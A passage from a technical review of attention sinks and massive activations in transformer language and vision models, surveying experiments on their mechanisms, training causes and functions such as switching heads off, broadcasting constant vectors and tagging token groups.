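For a sink to work as a gate, queries at nearly every position must give it a high score. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token's key in Llama 3 8B is shorter than the average key but points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Its value vector is also much shorter than average. They liken the sink to a bias in the scores that absorbs attention without contributing to the output.

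*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how such a score arises in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Unlike Llama, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector at the start. It also adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. The score for position $j$ therefore includes the dot product of the query bias with that position's key, which is the same whichever position is attending.

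This dot product is unusually large at the first position. The first layer's feed-forward block turns the first position vector into one with extremely large values at three coordinates, an example of massive activations. In later layers, the key matrices map these coordinates onto directions that match the query biases, so nearly every head gives the first position a high score, whatever the current token is.

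To test this account, Ran-Milo and colleagues altered the model while it processed 300 texts of 40 tokens each, taken from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position.

| Change to the model | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
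| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Zero the three relevant columns of the key matrices | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns of the key matrices | 0.563 |

The sink thus depends on the position signal and hardly at all on which token comes first. The query biases, feed-forward blocks and key matrices all contribute, but disabling any one of them leaves a substantial sink, so there must be other contributors.

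None of these components is necessary for sinks in transformers generally. Drawing on earlier studies, Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also form in models without query biases, models without feed-forward blocks and models without position encoding. Sinks must therefore form in different ways in different networks. Removing one component may not prevent them, because training may produce them in another way.

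They suggest that sinks keep appearing because the computation requires them, which would fit the necessity theorem. But they acknowledge that the GPT-2 experiments concern how the model produces a sink, not what the sink is for. Mutual reinforcement during training could also produce sinks in many architectures, including in heads that would work about as well without one.

### Giving heads another way to switch off

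Under the no-op explanation, heads use sinks because softmax gives them no other way to add nothing. If so, sinks should weaken or disappear in models that give heads another way.

So far, removing the requirement that weights sum to one has prevented sinks, as predicted. Gu and colleagues trained language models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately from its own score, and no sinks formed. When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU attention on their artificial language, the model learned both rules within about 200 steps without forming a sink or shrinking the BOS token's value vector. These results are strong evidence that normalisation helps cause sinks, but weaker evidence about what sinks do in softmax models, because changing the attention function also changes much else, including how far heads mix information between tokens.

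Bondarenko and colleagues tried a smaller change, which they call clipped softmax. It stretches the softmax weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\text{softmax}(x) + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\; \gamma \le 0.$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A head can then switch off by spreading its attention evenly over 128 tokens, which gives each one a weight of 0.008 before clipping. In BERT models trained this way, the largest activation fell from 735 to 20, and perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41. Setting $\zeta$ to 1.03 and $\gamma$ to 0, which allows weights of exactly one but not exactly zero, left the largest activation at 741. The drop therefore depended on allowing weights of exactly zero. However, the experiment measured extreme activations,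 so it supports the no-op account of sinks only indirectly.

Their other design, gated attention, adds an explicit gate. At each position, a small learned function of the input produces a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. This number has the same role as $g$ in the algebra above, but setting it doesn't require moving attention to a sink. In BERT, the gates increase the parameter count by less than 0.009%. Ran-Milo, citing other researchers' experiments, lists gated attention among the designs in which sinks do not appear.

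Other designs keep softmax and add something for the sink to be. In 2023, Miller proposed adding one to the denominator:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{c_j}}{1 + \sum_m e^{c_m}}.$$

As *ReLIC* (2024) explains, this is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are both zero. The weights on the real tokens can now sum to almost zero. But the built-in sink always has a score of 0, so the gate closes only when every real token's score is well below zero. To get the same $g$ as in the worked example, A, B and C would each need a score of −6.

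When Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with this change, it still depended on the first tokens of the text. Its perplexity on a sample from a book was 29,214 with only recent tokens, 19.90 when it also kept the first token, and 18.01 when it kept the first four. They trained another model with a learned placeholder token at the start of every text. That model reached 18.01 with just the placeholder and recent tokens, and keeping more of the first tokens did not improve it. Training can make the placeholder's score as high as necessary because its key is learned. The added 1 is equivalent to a fixed score of 0, which may explain why it did not replace ordinary sinks, but the experiment did not test this directly.

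*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes the version in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, which removes that limitation by replacing the 1 in the denominator with $e^s$, where $s$ is a learned score. This acts like a sink with an adjustable score and a value vector of exactly zero. If ordinary sinks exist only to switch heads off, this change should make them unnecessary.

Lai, Xu and colleagues, mainly at the Chinese AI company MiniMax, gave each head in a 10-billion-parameter pilot model a learned sink score of this kind (*MiniMax Sparse Attention*, 2026). The learned sink took much of the attention in some heads, but in others it received little and the first token continued to act as the sink. Perplexity on a set of tasks for AI agents did not consistently improve, and they left the learned sink out of their final design.

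This result counts against the simplest version of the no-op explanation but leaves several others open. The learned score is the same at every position, whereas the first token's score depends on the query, so a head can use the first token to switch off more fully at some positions than at others. The two sinks may also be interchangeable. If both have value vectors of zero and scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, together they behave exactly like a single sink with the score $\ln(e^{s_1} + e^{s_2})$. Moving attention from one to the other would then do little to reduce the training loss, and chance could largely determine which one dominates in a given head. Finally, some heads may add a useful vector from the first token, which a sink with no value vector can't supply.

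Measuring the length of the first token's value vector in the remaining heads would help decide between these possibilities. Lai and colleagues compared attention and perplexity, but neither measure can distinguish a second off switch from a sink that contributes to the output.

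## Massive activations as constants inside the network

The sink token usually differs from other tokens in its residual stream as well. A few of its coordinates are in the hundreds or thousands, while a typical coordinate is below 1. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and loosely defined an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, on a short text that produced about 40,000 activations, the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2.

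Massive activations consistently appear in the same places within a given model. In Llama 2 7B, they occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Llama 2 13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral 8x7B also has them at words such as "and" and "of".

Massive activations are numbers in the residual stream, and they usually occur at the same tokens as sinks, which are patterns in the attention weights. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards most of the attention goes to the tokens that carry them. But models can have either one without much of the other. Massive activations also differ from outlier features, an older term for coordinates that are fairly large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, none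 of which had massive activations.

### Rise, plateau and fall

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the large values appear abruptly in the output of block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer. They stay nearly constant until block 62, which adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the values rise at block 14 of 72 and fall at blocks 70 and 72. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar jump at the second layer of Llama 3.2 1B, with almost no change in the middle layers.

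On the plateau, the residual stream carries the values forward almost unchanged, because what the blocks in between add to these coordinates is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

The rise is harder to explain, because normalisation gives every block an input of the same length. The gated feed-forward blocks of these models multiply two vectors entry by entry, and for the tokens in question the nonlinear function changes almost nothing. Each output coordinate is therefore a weighted sum of products of two linear functions of the input $h$, which makes it quadratic in $h$. For the coordinates that become massive, a single direction dominates this sum:

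$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d_{\text{model}} \cos^2\theta.$$

Here $s$ is a vector of length 1, $\lambda_k$ is a large constant that depends only on the weights, and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $h$. The second step holds because $h$ has length $\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}$ after normalisation. A token whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5 gets an output 100 times as large as one whose cosine is 0.05.

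All the massive coordinates share nearly the same direction $s$, so they grow in fixed proportion to one another. Measurements by Sun, Chen and colleagues fit this account. Over 100 texts, the two largest activations in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. Each standard deviation is 5.5% of the size of its mean, as expected if a common factor scaled both activations.

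Almost any token's vector aligns with $s$ if the token comes first in the text. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary first, 127,956 developed massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and these maps turn its vector towards $s$. Something similar happens to full stops and line breaks, because many early heads at these positions attend mostly to the token itself.

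A gated feed-forward block makes the rise sudden, but models can develop large values without one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different blocks and recorded the largest activation in each. The largest activation was 3,818 with gated blocks and 3,369 with the older ungated design. It reached 688 with purely linear blocks and 637 with attention blocks only, and in both cases the values built up gradually over many layers.

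### What normalisation does to a very large number

Consider a token whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. Its length is

$$\sqrt{1000^2 + 4095} \approx 1002.$$

RMS normalisation multiplies every coordinate by $\sqrt{4096}/1002$, or about 0.0639. The large coordinate becomes 63.9 and each of the others becomes 0.064. Without the large value, the vector would have length 64, and normalisation would leave every coordinate at 1. The massive activation therefore makes every other coordinate roughly 16 times smaller in the copy that the next block receives.

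This makes the vectors of such tokens nearly identical. Suppose a second token also has 1,000 in that coordinate but −1 in all the others, so the two tokens differ in every other coordinate. Their vectors still have a cosine similarity of 0.992. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same effect in Llama 2 7B. The vectors of different tokens with massive activations varied before block 4 and pointed in almost the same direction after it.

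Increasing the large value further barely changes its value after normalisation. At 2,000, it would normalise to 63.97, and it can never exceed 64, the square root of the number of coordinates. Variation between texts also has little effect when the massive coordinates rise and fall together. In Llama 2 7B, the averages of 2,557 and −1,507 normalise to about 55.1 and −32.5 if the rest of the vector is negligible, and raising both averages by 5.5% does not change either result.

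In a model with a BOS marker, the first position is the same for every text. Qwen3 4B has no such marker, so its first token can be any word. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it inputs from several tasks and found that, once the massive activation had appeared, the first token's vector kept nearly the same length and direction across inputs and through the middle layers. Information about the first word remains in the small coordinates of the stream, but the blocks that read the normalised copy get very little of it until a late block cancels the large values.

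If the normalised vector is always approximately $c$, a head's key and value at that position are always approximately $W_K c$ and $W_V c$, which depend on the weights and hardly at all on the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as implicit parameters that in effect give each head an extra key and value, although the model's design includes neither. A constant key can give the sink a reliably high score, and if the value matrix shrinks $c$, attending to the sink adds almost nothing to the head's output.

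### The bias interpretation

Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed that these constants act as biases, which are fixed numbers or vectors that a layer adds regardless of its input. In two Llama 2 models, they changed the massive activations once, at the layer where those activations first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

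| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B perplexity | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 2 13B perplexity | Llama 2 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four massive activations destroyed the 7B model's performance, while zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. The model depends on the mean $m$ of the massive activations but not on the deviation $d(x)$. They are thus a clear case of default activity that matters to a model but carries no information about the text.

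Sun, Chen and colleagues also split the attention output into the contribution from these tokens and the contribution from all others. On the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the first word and the first full stop together contributed almost the same vector at every position, and this vector was very similar on other texts. They suggest that models store biases at the first token because every training text has one. Full stops and line breaks carry little meaning, so overwriting them loses little information.

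The zeroing test doesn't show which use of the constant matters. Without the large activation, the token gets an ordinary key and value vector, so heads can no longer use it as an off switch or take a useful fixed vector from it. Either loss could ruin the model.

### What trained models need

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations serve a function or are an artifact of transformer design and training. Some of their experiments alter a finished model, which tests whether that model needs its massive activations at inference. Others train a new model under changed conditions, which tests whether a model needs to develop them to perform well. The answers can differ, because a finished model may depend completely on massive activations that a differently designed model would never have developed.

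Like the zeroing test, an experiment by Li (2026) in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* concerns inference. In each of three models, Li held the three coordinates with the largest activations at zero or at the layer's median throughout the residual stream. The table shows average attention to the BOS token and cross-entropy (the model's loss on the text) before and after this change.

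| | GPT-2 | Pythia 410M | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to BOS | 0.547 → 0.550 | 0.640 → 0.713 | 0.675 → 0.049 |
| Cross-entropy | 3.8 → 8.3 | 3.4 → 9.2 | 3.2 → 14.1 |

All three models failed badly, while holding three random coordinates fixed raised the loss by at most 0.18. Only Llama lost its sink, so its massive activations produce the sink, as the normalisation account predicts. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the damage must have come from something other than a loss of attention to the first token, although that token's value vector may have changed. Li attributes the difference to architecture, because Llama uses RMS normalisation while the other two use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean. This is only a reasonable guess, since there were just three models and they also differ in size and much else. The test also used only eight sequences, and fixing whole coordinates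 in every layer is a harsher intervention than Sun, Chen and colleagues' single change.

The GPT-2 result seems to conflict with Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding that GPT-2's sink weakens when the key matrices cannot read three massive coordinates. Normalisation may explain the difference. Blocking the key matrices leaves the large values in the stream, so the rest of the first token's vector stays small after normalisation. Removing the values from the stream makes normalisation enlarge the rest, including any other signals that help to form the sink.

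Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, separate massive activations from the constant vectors they produce. To fit a trained model's activations into low-precision formats, they cap the massive ones and insert precomputed vectors to restore their effect. The compressed models perform about as well as those from the best comparable methods. This suggests that a trained model depends on the near-constant vector after normalisation, which can be supplied without activations in the thousands.

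The model may not need that vector at full strength either. Shi and colleagues weakened the fixed direction without removing it by masking some of the coordinates that normalisation amplifies most in the input to attention. In a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, this raised accuracy from 53.77% to 54.32% on MMLU and from 86.69% to 87.54% on a set of science questions, with no further training. The gains are small, but full removal had been catastrophic in the other experiments.

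Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose a different function for massive activations, which is to protect a network against adversarial perturbations (tiny input changes chosen to cause errors). A unit in a feed-forward block switches on or off when a weighted sum of its inputs crosses a threshold. If one input is enormous, the sum usually lies far from the threshold, so a small disturbance to the other inputs won't flip the unit.

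To test this, they zeroed the four largest activations in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare. The share of its predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 59.4% to 2.0%, but zeroing four random activations left it at 57.3%. However, zeroing the largest activations also cut accuracy without any attack from 63.5% to 26.0%, and a model damaged that badly might be unstable for many reasons. The large values in this GPT also occur at every token, which makes them more like outlier features than massive activations. The accompanying proof leaves out attention and normalisation, even though normalisation limits the effect of a large value in a language model. Fahradyan and colleagues did find large activations in image classifiers that are not transformers, so attention sinks can't be the only reason networks develop them.

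### Whether training needs them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues make the most direct case that massive activations are an artifact. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, except when they varied that number. The sink ratio in the table measures how many heads give the first token a large share of their attention.

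| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalise each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalise only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace RMS normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Give each head a gate that depends on the current input | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
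| Compute the loss only at positions 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Normalising each block's output, which stops any one block from writing an enormous value into the stream, cut the largest activation by 86% but left sinks almost as common as before. Training only on predictions with a long context left few sinks but increased the largest activation eightfold. Either phenomenon can therefore be reduced without reducing the other, and none of these changes made perplexity worse. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the two occur together because of the standard design, in which each block normalises its input but not its output.

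Other changes to training have similar effects. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head in a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value, and the model reached the same performance without developing massive activations. A model with a learned sink token at the start of the text still developed them. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose heads have learned sink scores, has no massive activations, though some of its coordinates are still large across tokens. Su and colleagues describe a recipe called Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which combines a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) with two other changes to prevent extreme activations without slowing training.

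These results show that good language models can develop without massive activations, but not that massive activations do nothing in the models that have them. Explicit biases and gates replace a function that massive activations serve in those models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also judged their models' performance only by perplexity, a broad measure that can miss the loss of a particular ability.

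Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that the job lies in training itself. Gradients flow backwards through the same attention weights that carry information forwards. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's weighted average at position $i$, the gradient for the value vector at position $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_{i \ge j} \alpha_{ij}\, g_i.$$

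If 1,000 later positions each give the sink a weight of 0.9, and the gradients at those positions are identical, the sink's value vector receives 900 times the gradient at any one of them. In practice the gradients are only partly aligned. In the models Chen, Lin and Yao measured, which included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

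A massive activation reduces this pressure. During backpropagation through RMS normalisation, the upper limit on the gradient's size is inversely proportional to the root-mean-square of the token's coordinates. This root-mean-square is about 15.7 for the token with one coordinate at 1,000 and 1 for the token without it. Once a massive activation has made the token's vector nearly constant, increasing it further hardly changes the forward computation but still shrinks the gradient, which would explain why training pushes these values so far past that point.

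If this is right, weakening the gradient by other means should remove the massive activations and leave the sinks. Chen, Lin and Yao's V-scale multiplies each value vector by $r/(r+C)$, where $r$ is the vector's squared length and $C$ is a constant learned for each head. For a short vector with $r = C/10$, the factor is 0.09, and most of the gradient shrinks by the same factor. In a 300-million-parameter model, V-scale reduced the ratio between the first token's gradient and those of its neighbours from 40.3 to 5.6. Massive activations became much smaller, while the sinks stayed strong.

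V-scale also shortens value vectors in the forward pass, so a control model kept the ordinary forward pass and changed only the gradients. It gave a similar result, which makes this experiment the best evidence that massive activations respond to a real pressure during training. The evidence applies only to training, because a finished model has no gradients to regulate. The experiment also shows that massive activations are replaceable. A V-scale model with a billion parameters performed about as well as the standard model on common benchmarks, and better at retrieving one of several facts from a long text (62.0% against 48.3% at 8,192 tokens).

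McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, add that no single coordinate is special. In a 51-million-parameter model, the gradient followed the token's overall size whichever large coordinate they removed. When they removed the largest and resumed training, it grew back, but other coordinates of similar size behaved in much the same way. Three copies of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seed had no top-three coordinates in common.

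Weight decay, a standard training setting that steadily shrinks the weights, largely controls how large massive activations get. In McClendon and colleagues' runs, the peak was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay rate, so cutting the rate to a quarter would roughly double the peak. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw the largest activation rise from 3,818 to 12,275 without weight decay, while perplexity got slightly worse. The size of a massive activation therefore seems to depend more on the training settings than on anything the model has to compute.

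*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested a different version of the artifact hypothesis. The residual stream serves both as scratch space and as the place where the model keeps its answer, and massive activations might be a way of managing the conflict between these two uses. Vemula split the stream in two. Layers could write to and erase from the scratch stream but only add to the answer stream, and by the end of training the model read its predictions from the answer stream alone. If the conflict were the cause, the answer stream should have stayed free of outliers.

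Massive activations did not disappear from the answer stream of a model with 290 million parameters. The stream's largest coordinate was on average 7.0 times the median one, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model, but it was 3.36 times as large at the first token as over all tokens. Penalizing writes to the answer stream raised this first-token ratio to 4.69. Vemula takes the result as evidence that massive activations have a function, but doesn't say which.

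This is weaker support than the V-scale experiment. The answer stream gets everything it contains from the scratch stream, and its outlier was in the same coordinate as the scratch stream's, so the model may have copied it. The standard model's concentration on the first token was only 1.01, so its outlier was not a typical massive activation. Vemula trained one model per design, none larger than 290 million parameters. One that normalised its queries and keys had a concentration of 0.13 at about the same perplexity, so models of this size can evidently predict text equally well without a large value at the first token.

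## Sinks that carry information or limit mixing

A massive activation makes the sink's value vector nearly constant, but the vector can still have an ordinary length. In that case, a head that attends to the sink adds almost the same vector at every position instead of adding nothing. Fesser and colleagues developed a test that separates no-op sinks from broadcast sinks and found both kinds in the same vision models.

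### Two tasks, one attention map

The first experiments used toy tasks, where it was known what a head had to do. In the no-op task described earlier, the share of positions where the head had to add nothing ranged from 10% to 90%. A sink formed in every case, and it formed fastest when that share was about half. A sink also formed when the head had to shrink its output rather than remove it.

In the broadcast task, the model has to send information to every position. A two-layer transformer receives 32 random vectors, and the source $j^*$ is the one with the largest dot product with a fixed direction. The correct output at position $i$ is

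$$y_i = x_i + R\,x_{j^*},$$

where $R$ is a fixed rotation. The model therefore has to find the source and copy its rotated content everywhere, without losing what was already at each position.

After training, the heads in layers 1 and 2 put 92.9% and 96.7% of their attention on the source. Each attention map had one bright column, as in the no-op task, but its position varied with the input. To test what the source's value vectors contributed, Fesser and colleagues replaced them in one layer at a time without changing the attention weights. They measured the error against both the correct output and a "swapped" output containing the source from another input.

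| Change | Layer 1: error | Layer 1: error against swapped output | Layer 2: error | Layer 2: error against swapped output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 1.91 | 0.05 | 1.91 |
| Set the source's value vector to zero | 4.37 | 6.88 | 3.07 | 3.15 |
| Use the source's value vector from another input | 0.10 | 1.87 | 1.95 | 0.23 |
| Use an ordinary value vector from another input | 0.26 | 1.89 | 2.01 | 2.12 |

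In layer 2, inserting another input's source vector brought the output close to the swapped output, so this vector carries the content that the model broadcasts. The same change in layer 1 had almost no effect. But zeroing did more damage in layer 1 than in layer 2, so a researcher who relied on zeroing would have wrongly concluded that layer 1 carries this content.

### Telling the two apart in trained models

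For trained models, Fesser and colleagues combine two measurements. One is the length of the sink's value vector divided by the average length of the other tokens' value vectors. The other is the stable rank of the head's update. If the rows of a matrix $U$ are the vectors that the head adds at each position, and $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are its singular values, then

$$\text{sr}(U) = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

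The stable rank is 1 if every row is a multiple of the same vector, and 10 if the matrix has ten perpendicular rows of equal length. A sink with a very short value vector is probably a no-op. A value vector of ordinary length and a stable rank near 1 together suggest a broadcast.

Stable rank alone would not be enough. Suppose a sink receives 95% of the attention and the other tokens have value vectors of length 1. If the sink's value vector also has length 1, it contributes a shared vector of length 0.95, the other tokens add at most 0.05, and the stable rank is close to 1. If the sink's value vector has length 0.01, it contributes about 0.01. The other tokens may contribute more than that, in which case the stable rank depends mostly on them.

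In DINOv2-G, a large image model from Meta, the sinks formed two clusters. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the average length. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank of about 1. OpenAI's CLIP image model also had both kinds. In DINOv2-G, the sink also moved with depth from the class token (an extra token that summarizes the image) to certain image patches.

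These measurements only describe the sinks, so Fesser and colleagues also intervened on them and recorded how much the model's final patch vectors changed.

| Change | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | little change | large change |
| Use the head's average sink value, or one from another image | little change | much smaller change than with an ordinary value |
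| Use an ordinary value vector | large change | large change |
| Remove attention to the sink | large change | large change |

Removing attention to the sink disrupts the model in both cases, because a head with a no-op sink can no longer switch off and a head with a broadcast sink can no longer add the shared vector. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to change the value vector and the attention separately, as *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) does for image generators.

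Most of what the broadcast sinks in the trained models send is the same for every image, whereas the toy model sent different content for each input. A sink can thus pass both parts of the diagnostic for a broadcast and still send the rest of the network very little information about the current input.

### Registers and gates

Some vision transformers have registers, which are extra learned tokens that take part in attention alongside the image patches. They start out the same for every image, and the model discards them at the end. Darcet and colleagues introduced them in 2024 as a workspace for information about the whole image. In a version of DINOv2-G with four registers, nearly all the attention that had gone to sinks at the class token and patches went to the registers instead. Most of the register sinks were no-ops and fewer were broadcasts, so both kinds of sink moved to the registers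 but neither disappeared.

Registers can still improve a model. Fesser and colleagues trained large vision transformers from scratch, with three runs per design. Adding registers barely changed image classification accuracy (69.3% with them, 69.4% without). But on tasks that label every pixel, overlap with the correct labels rose from 0.166 to 0.187 on one dataset and from 0.438 to 0.499 on another.

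They also trained models with gated attention, which lets a head switch off without a sink. Another design added a global pathway, which averages information from all tokens and returns the result to each one. In the toy task, the model had kept broadcasting through attention with the pathway alone, so they added a penalty to discourage attention from adding the same vector everywhere.

| Design | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | Image classification | Pixel labels (overlap) |
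|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.601 |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.595 |
| Global pathway with penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.527 |
| Gates and global pathway with penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.610 |

The no-op explanation predicts that gates will eliminate no-op sinks, but it doesn't explain why broadcast sinks become about 40 times as common. Fesser and colleagues conclude that making suppression explicit shifts shared computation towards broadcast sinks. A simpler possibility is that a gated head no longer needs a short value vector at the sink, because its gate can cancel whatever the sink contributes. The counts can't rule this out because they use attention weights and value vectors from before the gate is applied, so a head with a closed gate could be counted as broadcasting while adding nothing.

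The counts also depend on the definition of a sink. A head counted if at least 90% of positions gave the same token at least half of their attention. When every position had to do so, the standard model had at most 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so gates had almost none to remove. Broadcast sinks still rose under this stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56 per image. Sinks were rare in all four models. Each count covers 368 heads, so 3.80 sinks per image is about 1% of them.

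The model with the fewest sinks also performed worst, which is evidence against using the number of sinks to measure quality. But Fesser and colleagues trained only one model per design in this comparison, and the two with a global pathway also started from different initial settings.

### Sinks as labels for groups of tokens

A constant vector can carry information if only some tokens receive it. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, call this "catch, tag, release". A group of tokens attends to a sink (catch), and the head adds the sink's value vector to each of them (tag). The tokens then keep the tag in the residual stream, where later layers can use it to pick out the group (release).

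They illustrate this with a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. Each number $x$ enters as the vector $(x, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large. In the first layer, the attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors, which is $s$ for a number and the separator and $x_i x_k + 1$ for two numbers.

In the sequence 3, 5, separator, 2, 4, 6, with $s = 100$, the scores between numbers are at most 37, so 2, 4 and 6 give the separator nearly all their attention. The mask prevents 3 and 5 from attending to the separator. The value matrix erases the first coordinate and reverses the sign of the second, so the separator adds 100 to the second coordinate of each number after it. The second coordinates of 2, 4 and 6 become 99, while those of 3, 5 and the separator become 0. The second layer attends only to tokens with a large second coordinate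 and reads their first coordinates. It gives 2, 4 and 6 equal weight and outputs their average, 4.

The separator's value vector is the same in every sequence, so the information lies in the attention weights, which determine which tokens receive it. Replacing the sink's value vector with one from another input would not reveal this, because the weights stay the same. Fesser and colleagues found that broadcast sinks tolerate this replacement, which is compatible with tagging except where all positions attend to the sink about equally.

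Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with a particular choice of weights computes an average by tagging. This shows that tagging is sufficient for the task but leaves open whether other solutions exist, so the theorem is weaker than their claim that simple tasks such as averaging "necessitate" this mechanism.

The paper's evidence from a real language model comes from Phi-3 Medium, an open model from Microsoft. A head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs formed groups according to which sink each token attended to. Similar groups appeared in the residual stream at layer 17. Tagging would produce these later groups, but so could other similarities between tokens that attend to the same sink, such as their position in the text.

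Zhang and colleagues also compared three methods of compressing Phi-3 Medium by 50%. One of them, OATS, keeps a low-rank part of each weight matrix and preserved sinks that the other two destroyed. The three compressed models had similar accuracy on MMLU with no worked examples in the prompt, but the OATS model's advantage grew as the number of examples rose to five. A model compressed with SparseGPT did not improve with more examples. Tags might help a model keep the examples apart, but the low-rank part of the weights surely does more than create sinks, so the experiment doesn't show that tagging caused the difference.

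A later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, reports that tags carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. The evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the no-op explanation describes the sink at the first token, while tagging describes sinks that appear later and depend on the text. Others have also found differences between these groups. Wong, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, describe sinks that form in the middle layers of language models, as the sink at the first token weakens. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* presents a classifier trained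 to detect false statements from the attention that sinks receive. The classifier relied most on sinks with long value vectors, even though it had no access to those vectors. This is only a correlation, but we would not expect it if all sinks were idle.

### Why adding nothing can be useful

Barbero and colleagues accept that many sinks are no-ops and ask why so many would be useful to a model. Every attention head mixes information between positions, and repeated mixing makes the vectors at different positions more alike. In a deep model with a long context, the tokens could become hard to distinguish. Sinks would prevent this by letting most heads leave the residual stream unchanged.

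To measure mixing, they ask how much a small change to token $i$ at the start can alter the vector at position $j$ after $L$ layers. They prove the bound

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}.$$

Here $C$ bounds how much any layer can amplify a change, and each path goes from $i$ to $j$ with one step per layer. The weight $\bar\alpha$ of a step is the sum of the attention weights of all heads, plus a term for the residual stream if the step stays at the same position.

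A sink weakens every route between ordinary tokens. If each head gives ordinary tokens only a fraction $g$ of its attention, a route that moves between positions $k$ times contributes $g^k$ times as much as it would without the sink. With $g = 0.1$ and three moves, the route contributes one thousandth as much. A change to a later token also cannot travel through the first token, because the mask prevents the first token from attending to later ones. This calculation gives only an upper limit on sensitivity, and it ignores normalisation and the effect of a changed token on the attention weights.

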